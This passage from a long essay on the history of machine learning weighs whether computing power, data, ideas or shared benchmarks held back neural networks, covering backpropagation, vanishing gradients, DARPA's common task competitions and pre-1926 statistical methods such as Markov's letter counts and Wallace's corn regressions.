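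He gives four examples. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of chess positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

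The two games support the case for computing power better than speech and vision do. A Go program, like DeepMind's Atari player, can make its own examples, so more computing also produces more data. More computing would not have given IBM recordings of people talking or the text of the Hansards. Sutton says deep learning for speech used "huge training sets", so speech supports the case for data about as well as it supports his case for computing power.

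Sutton's critics say he underrates the knowledge that remains in the winning programs. In a thread reported in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, Shimon Whiteson of Oxford points out that convolutional networks and LSTMs are designs that embody human knowledge. A convolutional network, for example, assumes that an edge looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, which reduces both the arithmetic and the data it needs. Suppose one layer of a network turns a picture of 32 × 32 pixels into a grid of 28 × 28 outputs. If every output connects to every pixel, the layer has 802,816 weights and does as many multiplications. A convolutional layer that applies the same 5 × 5 patch of weights everywhere has 25 weights and does 19,600 multiplications, about one forty-first as many.

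Michael Nielsen quotes a stronger objection from the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning unless the program has the symmetries of the physics built in. Learning those symmetries from examples seems to take vastly more data and computing power. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more where people have little reliable knowledge to build in. A symmetry of physics is exact, unlike chess players' intuitions, which are hard to write down.

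People have come to accept the lesson through experience as much as argument. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie describes spending months at Oxford on elaborate network designs. In 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power outperformed them. He now writes of a "Compute Theory of Everything", which he traces to Moravec's 1976 essay.

### Why better ideas might have changed little

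Sutton's rule doesn't explain why nobody proved the general methods right decades earlier. The independent writer Gwern Branwen tries to explain this in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter. He asks why he and nearly everyone else ignored neural networks even though events went much as Moravec and a few others had predicted.

He begins with slow computers and small datasets. A general method does badly under these conditions because it has to learn everything from examples, while a rival with built-in knowledge starts ahead. Running either method at a larger size is too expensive, so nobody can see that the rival will stop improving, and it gets the money and students. Neural networks then get little research, which keeps their results poor, and the poor results seem to justify the neglect. *Headroom for AI development* gives a similar account of speech recognition,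 where researchers concentrated on hidden Markov models for decades at the expense of other designs. In Sutton's essay, those models are the general method that beat hand-built knowledge, so a method can succeed by being more general and later hold back one that is more general still.

Gwern then argues that researchers could not have made up for the lack of computing power by thinking harder. He says that with the right techniques they could have produced impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers of the time. But they could find those techniques only through many failed runs, and nobody would give them a supercomputer for that. They had to wait until runs were cheap enough to do with almost no funding.

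For example, suppose a network requires five design choices with three options each, and only one of the 243 combinations works. If failures give no hint of what went wrong, finding that combination would take 122 runs on average. The search would cost $6.1 million at $50,000 a run, but $6,100 at $50 a run. Even at the higher price, someone who already knew the right combination could have demonstrated it in one run for $50,000.

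Gwern concludes that having better ideas earlier would have made little difference. Convolutions in the 1970s would have sped things up "only a little". Backpropagation in the 1950s would have had hardly any networks to train. Residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, had no effect when they appeared in the 1980s and became important only after researchers reinvented them in 2015. He says there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks triumph in the 1970s.

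This argument is weak because it assumes that researchers learn nothing from failures. If each correct choice brings a visible improvement, a researcher can settle the five choices one at a time in at most 15 runs. Some of the missing techniques were like this. Anyone can see why the signal fades by multiplying the slopes of ten logistic curves by hand, and Krizhevsky's team showed the benefit of max(0, x) on a small network. Gwern also writes that if researchers had known what they were doing from the start, capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s. By the test for a bottleneck, this makes knowledge of the right techniques a missing input in the 1980s, even if cheap computing was the most likely way to get it.

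Moravec's own figures weaken this case for the 1970s. Liu reports that by about 1985 researchers could train networks with four layers and around 10,000 parameters. If AI computers ran at about 1 MIPS throughout the 1970s and 1980s, a PDP-10 in 1975 could have trained the same networks. A fully connected network needs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each example. Even at ten instructions per operation, a month of computer time would be enough to train on about four million examples, or 10,000 examples more than 400 times each. The PDP-10 cost far more than a 1985 workstation and many people shared it, so researchers could have run fewer experiments. Still, backpropagation might have brought the revival of the 1980s forward by a decade. Gwern could answer that this revival faded too, and that an earlier one would have faded for longer.

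He also says that neural networks lacked results rather than ideas. That is not entirely true of the slump after 1990, when a good result could fail to change minds. Norvig's interviewer remembers the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller saying in about 2003 that neural networks were the best at reading handwriting, but so ad hoc that people shouldn't focus on them. The slump also came just when, according to Moravec, AI researchers' computers were doubling in speed every year.

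### Whether different machines would have changed the order

Gwern treats computing power as one quantity that rises over time. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argues that the kind of machine matters too. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. If Hooker is right, building different computers could have changed which ideas succeeded first.

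Her main example is the neural network. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of those multiplications can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor handles instructions mostly one at a time and must keep fetching numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, as drawing a picture requires. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

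The available software also suited other approaches better than neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Norvig recalls that there was nothing to download in 1981, so students had to build everything themselves.

People trained four-layer networks in the 1980s, so Hooker goes too far in writing that training networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors wasn't possible. The cat experiment also shows that unsuitable hardware can do the job at a much higher price. It is fairer to ask how much time better-suited chips would have saved, and Jeffrey Dean's *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) gives figures for a rough answer. As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean hoped that training a network on 64 processors instead of one would let it solve more interesting problems. He now thinks neural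 networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, which arrived around 2008. He also reports that graphics chips sped up one neural network program nearly twentyfold in 2004 and some other learning programs by up to 72.6 times in 2008.

Multiplying speed by 72.6 takes about six doublings. According to Moravec, computers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months in the 1980s and 1990s, so such a chip would have put researchers six to nine years ahead. That is enough to change the order of events within a generation, and perhaps to bring neural networks ahead of support vector machines. Even with the chip, Dean would have needed more than ten thousand times as much computing power in 1990.

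Several groups did build unusual machines. Hooker says that most of those put into operation, including the Connection Machine of 1985, favoured logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. But Danny Hillis, whose company built the Connection Machine with neural networks in mind, said in his Web of Stories interview that the problem was its lack of speed. This supports Gwern more than Hooker. Later chips made for neural networks were promising, but each new version cost too much and had too few customers, while graphics chips had millions of customers who wanted to play games.

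*First Tragedy, then Parse (2023)* adds that researchers can influence hardware by writing programs for machines that don't exist yet, which creates a market for those machines. That is harder when, according to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. She thinks the lottery continues, citing the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialized for today's networks. *Beyond Moore's Law (2025)* raises the same concern about chips built for transformers. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

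### Supercomputers without datasets

The largest computers of the 1980s and 1990s count against the idea that only speed was missing. By Moravec's figures, a supercomputer of 1990 did a billion calculations a second, a thousand times as many as a typical AI researcher's machine, and the largest of 1998 did a trillion. If Dean's starting point was a computer of about 1 MIPS, his millionfold increase had arrived ten years before 2008, but only at a few sites.

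Moravec explains that these machines cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for physical simulations that nothing else could do, so nobody would use one to imitate a human when human labour was so much cheaper. Gwern would add that nobody had a result good enough to justify asking for time on one. Both explanations are plausible, but they change the claim from a lack of computing power to a lack of computing cheap enough to waste and of somebody willing to use it on neural networks.

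An organisation can have enough computing power and still be unwilling to use it. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and argued that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the hardware and money to do it but lacked the vision. He quotes Ilya Sutskever's view that the ideas were all there, and that the missing pieces had been labelled data, computing power and then "conviction".

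Data was also missing. A supercomputer in 1998 could have done AlexNet's arithmetic, but nobody had a million labelled pictures to train the network on. Even Sphinx II, the Carnegie Mellon speech program that Moravec uses as evidence, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings made by thousands of volunteers.

Gwern answers that datasets come later, because cheap computing leads to good results, which then justify collecting data. ImageNet reversed this order, because Fei-Fei Li built it while neural networks were out of favour. Cheap computing still helped her, though, since she could hardly have found the pictures without the web.

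The claim that computing power was missing needs to be narrow enough for evidence to count against it. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* attributes the progress of deep learning almost entirely to "hardware and making better use of hardware". Nearly any improved method makes better use of hardware, so under this wording new ideas could hardly count as a rival explanation.

The narrower claim about the 1970s is testable. Someone could use modern techniques to train a network on data that a 1975 laboratory could have collected, such as a few thousand handwritten digits, limiting the training to what a 1 MIPS computer could do in a month. If the network beat the best hand-coded program of the time at a job somebody would have paid for, a lack of computing power was not what stopped neural networks from being useful then. To test Gwern's wider argument, researchers would have to start without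 the modern techniques and see whether small experiments that used little computing power led them there.

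## The case that ideas and shared tests were missing

Anyone who trains a network today within the limits of a 1975 computer knows things that nobody knew in 1975, such as to use a suitable curve inside each neuron, to start from random weights of the right size and to find the corrections by backpropagation. Researchers worked these things out after 1926, and some of them took almost no data or machinery. This is the main argument that ideas were the missing input. A related argument is that until the late 1980s most AI researchers did not expect learning from data to succeed, and they had no common test that could have changed their minds.

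### Neurons that could learn

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a switch that adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They showed that networks of these switches can carry out logical operations, but a person had to choose the connections.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, made the connections adjustable in 1958. His perceptron changed its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer, and he proved that a single layer would reach a correct set of weights if one existed. Often none does. Suppose a neuron should give 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, this requires:

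- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, for one input alone
- b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, for neither input and for both

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding those in the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so more data or computing power would not help. Adding a second layer solves the problem, but Rosenblatt had no sound way to train both layers. Liu recounts in *The Backstory of Backpropagation* that Rosenblatt usually wired the first layer at random, froze it and trained only the second.

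The obstacle was the neuron's on-off switch. If a neuron's threshold is 0 and its inputs add up to 0.30, changing a weight so that they add up to 0.31 leaves the output at 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. With a smooth curve, the output changes slightly, and gradient descent can use the slope to adjust the weight.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff came very close to backpropagation in the early 1960s. They trained a single neuron, the Adaline, by gradient descent on the weighted sum of its inputs, before a threshold turned that sum into an on-or-off output. On their first machine, they set a 4 × 4 pattern with sixteen switches, read the error from a voltmeter and turned knobs to correct the weights. They then spent years trying to train two layers, but never replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Widrow later said they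 "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

This is probably the best example of a missing idea, since a smooth curve requires no extra data and little extra arithmetic. Rosenblatt's 1962 book even has a section on neurons with continuous outputs. Liu finds the oversight puzzling and offers several guesses, starting with bad luck. Researchers also believed that real neurons output only 0 or 1, and they distrusted gradient descent because it can get stuck at a poor solution. Liu thinks cheap computing and data would have let them discover that such solutions are usually good enough in large networks. If so, a lack of computing power contributed to the oversight.

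### Working out the corrections

In its original form, gradient descent goes through the whole dataset before each step. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed in 1951 that noisy estimates are enough if the steps shrink at the right rate. The steps must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The process can stop short of the answer if the steps shrink too fast, and it never settles if they don't shrink at all. A program can therefore correct its weights after every example, making a million small corrections from a million examples with about as much arithmetic as the original form needs for one.

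Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training many-layered networks this way in 1967. According to Schmidhuber, Amari and his student Saito trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers on patterns that a single layer could not separate. Widrow recalled that nobody knew about smooth neurons when he was working on the problem. Amari knew about them a few years later, but the researchers who had wanted the idea did not hear of his work.

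Backpropagation greatly reduced the arithmetic needed to calculate the slopes. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in the loss. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, experimented with an unpublished "jitters machine" that estimated one slope per cycle in this way. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights. Changing each in turn would take 18,630 runs per example, at about two operations per weight per run. Backpropagation needs about six operations per weight in total, or some 6,200 times less arithmetic. If computers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, hardware would have taken 13 to 19 years to make up the difference.

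But nobody would have trained NETtalk by changing one weight at a time. Sejnowski's own alternative was the Boltzmann machine, a kind of network that he and Hinton had developed, and he found backpropagation about ten times faster. That is a more realistic measure of backpropagation's advantage in 1983, and doubling computer speed three or four times would have matched it.

### Signals that fade or explode

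The signal that backpropagation sends to the early layers can fade, as it does through a chain of ten logistic curves. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis. It was easiest to see in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their own state back in, so that a hundred words act like a hundred layers. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, after 100 steps it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size, and the network can hardly learn that the first word affects the last. This is the *vanishing gradient* problem. If each step multiplies the signal by 1.1, it grows about 14,000 times and changes the weights far too much, which is the *exploding gradient* problem.

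The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, has memory cells that add new information to their old value. An error signal passing back through a cell is multiplied by 1 at each step, so it neither fades nor explodes. Learned gates control what the cell takes in and gives out, and a later version added a gate for forgetting.

Residual connections do something similar for networks with many layers. A residual layer turns x into x + f(x) instead of f(x), so the signal going back is multiplied by 1 plus the slope of f rather than by the slope alone. If that slope is 0.02 in each of 50 layers, ordinary layers shrink the signal to about 10⁻⁸⁵ of its size, while residual layers multiply it by 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. Schmidhuber writes that earlier networks of this type had at most a few tens of layers, and that his group's Highway Network, a close relative of the residual network,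 reached hundreds in 2015.

A network's starting weights must differ from one another and be the right size. If they are all equal, the neurons in a layer receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other, so a thousand neurons compute no more than one would. Hinton first told his colleague David Rumelhart that backpropagation would fail for this reason, but random starting weights solve the problem. Weights that are too large slow learning. If a neuron has 100 inputs of around 1 and random positive and negative weights of around 1, its weighted sum will typically be about 10 or −10. The slope of the logistic curve there is about 0.00005, so the neuron barely learns. With weights a tenth as large, the sum is about 1 or −1 and the slope is about 0.2.

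Convolution reduced the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic needed to process images, and attention helped with long texts. Without attention, a recurrent network has to compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Attention scores how relevant each earlier word is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information from those words. If two earlier words score 2 and 0, the usual formula gives the first a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the second 0.12. The network can then use information from a word a hundred places back in one step. The transformer relies on attention instead of recurrence.

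### Ideas that lay unused

Many of these ideas appeared decades before they became common, which seems to count against the view that ideas were missing. Schmidhuber gives most of the examples below, and the example of shortcuts comes from Liu's account of Rosenblatt's book.

| Idea | Early version | Wide use | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts past layers | Rosenblatt, 1962 | 2015 | Backpropagation, and networks deep enough to need them |
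| The curve max(0, x) | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1969 | About 2012 | Backpropagation through many layers |
| Convolutional layers | Fukushima, 1979 | About 2012 | Training by backpropagation, and fast chips |
| Pre-training on unlabelled data | Schmidhuber, 1991 | 2006 | Computing power |
| Attention | Schmidhuber, 1991 | 2017 | Computing power, and the step that makes the weights add up to 1 |

The long delays are real, although Schmidhuber treats a related idea as the idea itself in some of his claims to priority. His 1991 attention network, for example, resembles a simplified transformer. He also acknowledges that promoting his own group's work might look like a conflict of interest.

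Shortcuts and the curve max(0, x) are valuable mainly because they protect the signal that backpropagation sends to the early layers. In the 1960s hardly anyone was sending such a signal through many layers, so the two inventions had little use. An early date for an idea therefore doesn't show that people could have benefited from it then, because it may have depended on another idea that came later. For pre-training and attention, a lack of computing power is a more plausible explanation for the delay. Schmidhuber estimates that computers in the early 1990s were about a million times slower than computers of the same price in 2022.

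An experiment from 2010 separates the explanations better. Most researchers then believed that deep networks needed pre-training. Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics chips and set a record on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. The method and the digits were both old, so progress on this task had mainly lacked computing power. But the mistaken belief about pre-training had also discouraged people from trying. Others had run shallow networks on graphics chips in 2004, so the belief may have delayed this result by a few years.

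In 1993, however, a new idea was enough to solve tasks that needed more than 1,000 successive steps, even on the slow computers of the time. Schmidhuber's group stacked recurrent networks so that each passed on only the inputs it had failed to predict, which shortened the sequence for the next network.

### Discovering the same thing several times

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. Robert Merton later argued that this is the normal pattern in science. If several people find the same thing without knowing of each other's work, what they needed to find it must have been widely available, and the discovery probably did not depend on one exceptional person.

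Backpropagation fits this pattern well. Henry Kelley published a precursor in 1960 for control problems, such as steering a vehicle along the best path. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Paul Werbos reached it around 1971, partly by trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into equations. Rumelhart found it in the early 1980s by extending Widrow's rule to several layers. A forum post, *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*, adds a 1974 book by Alexander Galushkin in Moscow. Rumelhart counted "at least three" independent discoveries.

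These discoveries suggest that backpropagation was within reach from about 1960. Liu thinks that slightly generalizing a method widely known among control theorists in the 1950s would have been enough to produce it. The discoveries do not show that it was within reach in 1926, because the discoverers had digital computers, control theory or artificial neurons to work with.

Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out the ideas that nobody found. Suppose that an average of one person per decade would discover a particular idea. If discoveries happen independently and at random, there is a 37% chance that nobody finds it in a given decade, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. An idea can be within reach and still go unfound for ten years, which makes Liu's guess about bad luck reasonable.

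Independent discovery also does not mean that people will use the result. Werbos's committee at Harvard first told him to prove some theorems. He asked Minsky for support, explaining that the method needed smooth neurons, and Minsky answered that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". When Werbos simplified the work, the committee called it too trivial for a Harvard degree. He earned his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism and political change. The next year he lent the thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who lost track of it among his papers.

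Hinton's group was not much more receptive. When he asked for someone to program backpropagation, none of his ten or so students volunteered, because he had taught them that real neurons do not send each other decimal numbers. He wrote the program himself in a weekend. The weights it learned on the first problem looked wrong, and he was ready to give up until he noticed that the error was zero.

Minsky later gave a different reason for his lack of interest, saying in an interview that the idea was trivial, that it typically took 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, so this objection was partly justified. But it does not explain why the Harvard committee turned down a small demonstration, or why Hinton did not try a program that took him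 one weekend until he was desperate.

### A field built on rules

Minsky's doubts were typical of AI's leaders. In *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how the field's founders defined it around the logical manipulation of symbols and excluded neural networks. Four of these founders were among the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and they started the three leading American laboratories. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers cited work on neural networks much less often than symbolic work. In a later column, *Between the Booms*, Haigh writes that the dominant approaches from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability". Some research on learning from data did continue under the name of pattern recognition, mostly in engineering schools.

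The leaders had serious reasons. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun phrase in the second. A reader can tell because fruit flies exist and time flies do not. This suggested that a program needed such knowledge before it could handle language, and that people would have to supply it. Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author, objected more broadly in *One AI or Many?* that finding one mechanism in many systems does not explain them, because it leaves out their differences.

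IBM's speech group countered the argument about language by building a working system. Haigh uses Xiaochang Li's research to show how far the group departed from the usual view. Its director, Jelinek, credited its success to giving up the fixation on human expertise in language, and joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but it was hard to demonstrate to sceptics because a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

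In most of AI, no demonstration could have settled the matter anyway. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of how AI researchers judged progress based on interviews with 45 people, reports that groups demonstrated their programs on small problems they chose themselves, so their results could not be compared. DARPA, the American military research agency that paid for much of the work, gave large grants to a few laboratories and asked for little in return. According to a history the agency commissioned, its managers in the 1980s judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

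### The common task method

The change came from speech recognition, which had an especially bad reputation. John Pierce of Bell Labs had said the field attracted funders in the way that schemes for turning water into gasoline did, and it had lost most of its funding. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition that would let the agency measure what it was paying for. His colleague Charles Wayne organized the first one in 1987. A system from BBN Technologies based on the hidden Markov model, the statistical method IBM also used, narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won decisively.

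The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task framework. The statistician David Donoho lists its ingredients in *50 Years of Data Science*:

- public training data, with the correct answers attached
- competitors who all try to predict those answers
- a referee who scores each entry automatically on test data that the competitors cannot see

Hiding the test data exposes overfitting, and sharing the same test among groups makes small improvements easier to detect. If a program gets 20% of 1,000 test items wrong, luck in the choice of items typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points. Two groups with separate tests of that size could not tell whether a one-point difference between their programs was real. If both programs are tested on the same items, much of that luck cancels out, and a larger test reduces it further.

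Most of the progress came from small improvements. Liberman observed that error rates in these competitions fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit that depends on the task and the data. At 10% a year, 88% of the errors would be gone after twenty years, although no single year would look like a breakthrough. Competitors had to share their methods, so everyone could use each improvement in the next round.

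Other fields soon adopted the practice. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of public datasets online. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how using datasets as tests became central to applied machine learning. Cieri and colleagues note that the Linguistic Data Consortium began supplying language data while DARPA was running its programmes on the common task method. These datasets were both training material and a measure of progress, so the case for shared tests is hard to separate from the case for data. Unlike IBM's legal testimony, which helped one company, a public dataset with a scoring rule let dozens of groups find out which of their ideas worked.

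Donoho goes further and says machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields where people applied the common task method systematically. The match is striking, but it doesn't show that the method caused the success. Organizers choose tasks that have clear answers and enough data, and learning methods would do well on such tasks even without a competition. The first contest also came at a fortunate time. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", mostly, according to Koch and Peterson, because computers and digital data had been inadequate for them. The statistical system won only narrowly in 1987. Had the same contest been held ten years earlier, the rule-based approach might well have won and gained support.

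The better-supported claim is that shared tests changed researchers' minds. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was a stigma around neural networks, and that the field might have taken many more years to accept them without benchmarks (shared datasets with a scoring rule) such as ImageNet. An LSTM won three handwriting competitions in 2009, and a convolutional network from Schmidhuber's group won contests in Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011, but the field as a whole accepted neural networks only after AlexNet won a better-known competition by a wide margin.

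Koch and Peterson measured how quickly the field moved to deep learning in a sample of 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences. The rate of new papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on rival methods stayed flat. They think benchmarks discouraged new approaches, because a researcher whose work is judged by its score is safest making a small change to the current best method. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks reward accuracy, where large networks excel, and that the networks' opacity makes them harder to judge in any other way. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should put ideas before scores, partly because differences in the random starting numbers can be larger than the gains that papers report. If these criticisms are right, the benchmarks that revived neural networks could now be keeping researchers from noticing a better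 method.

Shared tests were possible before the 1980s, even without computers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that they appeared in the late 1950s, saw some use in the 1960s and were inactive through the 1970s. A referee in 1926 could have posted printed examples to competitors, locked the test answers in a safe and marked the entries by hand, provided the task was small enough for the competitors to do their calculations.

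## Methods for learning from data that existed by 1926

A competitor in such a contest would have had many methods to choose from. By 1926 a well-read statistician knew or could look up most of the mathematics in an introductory machine learning course.

| Mathematics | Origin | Use in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | Gottfried Leibniz, 1676 | Finds how a change in one formula affects another that depends on it |
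| Least squares | Adrien-Marie Legendre, 1805 | Fits linear formulas to data |
| Logistic curve | Pierre-François Verhulst, 1838 | Serves as a non-linearity and turns scores into probabilities |
| Gradient descent | Augustin-Louis Cauchy, 1847 | Improves parameters step by step |
| Correlation and regression | Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Udny Yule, 1880s and 1890s | Measures how quantities vary together and predicts one from several others |
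| Principal components | Pearson, 1901 | Summarizes many measurements in a few, without labelled examples |
| Maximum likelihood | Ronald Fisher, 1922 | Chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable |

People had used some of these tools for prediction from the beginning. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who said he had used least squares since about 1795, worked out in 1801 where astronomers should look for the lost dwarf planet Ceres. He adjusted the parameters of an orbit to fit earlier sightings. Schmidhuber counts this as perhaps the first famous example of pattern recognition by a shallow network. Gauss could also fit nonlinear formulas. He started from a guess at the parameters, replaced the formula with a linear approximation near that guess, solved for a correction by least squares and repeated the process.

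Verhulst derived the logistic curve to describe a population that grows until it runs out of room. If h is the population as a fraction of its maximum, then h grows at the rate h(1 − h) in suitable units of time. Programs that train networks of logistic neurons use the same expression for the slope of the curve.

### Markov's letters

On 23 January 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov described to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg a study of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. According to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013), he had spent hours sifting through its patterns of vowels and consonants. He went through 20,000 letters and found 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. A vowel followed another vowel 1,104 times and followed a consonant 7,534 times. This gives two probabilities:

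- a vowel after a vowel: 1,104 / 8,638 = 0.128
- a vowel after a consonant: 7,534 / 11,362 = 0.663

These are also the maximum-likelihood estimates. If p is the chance of a vowel after a vowel, the probability of the observed sequence is proportional to p¹¹⁰⁴ × (1 − p)⁷⁵³⁴, which is largest when p is 1,104 / 8,638. IBM's trigram model of the 1970s used the same kind of division to estimate word probabilities.

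Markov's two probabilities can be used to predict whether the next letter is a vowel or a consonant. Always guessing "consonant" is right 56.8% of the time, while guessing the opposite kind from the previous letter is right 75.3% of the time. Using the previous letter also lowers the usual loss for a language model, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what came next, from 0.987 to 0.762 bits per letter. Markov also counted 115 runs of three vowels and 505 runs of three consonants. With those counts, a model can use the previous two letters, which lowers the loss to 0.719. The best guess is the same in every case, but the model's probabilities are more accurate.

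Markov tested his figures against a quantity he had not fitted directly, the variance in the number of vowels across 200 blocks of 100 letters. The measured variance was 5.1. If the letters were independent, it would be about 24.5. The model based on one previous letter predicts 7.4, and the model based on two predicts 4.8. The model with more parameters therefore predicted the variance better, although this was not a test on new text.

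Markov had proved that some laws of probability hold for events that depend on each other, and he wanted a real example rather than a way to predict letters. Link points out in *Traces of the Mouth* that this was his primary interest and that he made no further comment on what the findings meant. A similar study of a text by Sergei Aksakov appeared in 1924, two years after Markov's death. Markov's model distinguishes only two kinds of letter and needs four probabilities. A table for predicting which of 32 letters comes next from the previous two would need about 33,000.

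### Wallace's corn judges

Henry A. Wallace, an Iowa farm editor who later became US vice-president, took up statistics to question the local custom of judging corn by its appearance. Judges at corn shows scored ears this way, and farmers chose seed by the same standards. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, had found that circumference was the only visible feature significantly related to yield, and that a judge could not identify the high-yielding ears.

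In *What Is in the Corn Judge's Mind?* (1923), Wallace asked what the judges were responding to. He had their scores for about 500 ears and measurements of several features, such as the length of the ear and the weight of the kernels. A simple correlation between each feature and the score can mislead, because long ears also tend to be heavy. Multiple regression separates the two. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the score has a correlation of 0.7 with length and 0.6 with weight, and that length and weight have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. On a standard scale, the regression weights are:

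- length: (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.61
- weight: (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.11

An ear's weight looked almost as important as its length, but most of its correlation with the ratings arose because heavy ears are long. Wallace calculated statistical weights of this kind from the real data and found that length influenced the judges most. His model learned to imitate human ratings from examples, as models trained on human feedback are meant to do. Both could reproduce the raters' preferences whether or not those preferences were good.

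Wallace used a version of regression developed by the geneticist Sewall Wright, who drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and put a number on each arrow. To find how much a distant cause matters, one multiplies the numbers along each path from the cause to the effect and adds the products. *Corn and Hog Correlations* (Wright, 1925) applies this method to the corn and hog markets as a single system and includes formulas for prediction. The chain rule uses the same calculation in a neural network whose neurons are linear.

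Knowledge of these methods had spread beyond a few specialists. Smith's *Correlation Theory and Method Applied to Agricultural Research* (1926), a US Department of Agriculture manual, covers regression on several factors at once, including the arithmetic, and has a chapter on curved relationships. To find these curves, analysts usually fitted a straight line for every factor, then plotted the remaining errors against each factor in turn. They drew a smooth curve through each plot by hand, recalculated the errors and repeated the process until the errors stopped shrinking. So people were already using repeated correction to learn the shapes of curves from data.

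Wallace kept promoting statistics in Iowa and helped found Iowa State's Statistical Laboratory in 1933 (David 1998, *Statistics in U.S. Universities in 1933*).

### Burgess's parole scores

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published his system for predicting parole outcomes in 1928, slightly after the cut-off, but the method required only counting, and Hornell Hart had proposed something similar in 1923. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the project to a scandal. In 1926 prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission, and Burgess wrote part of its report. Burgess was not mainly a statistician, and he sat in on a colleague's course to improve his skills.

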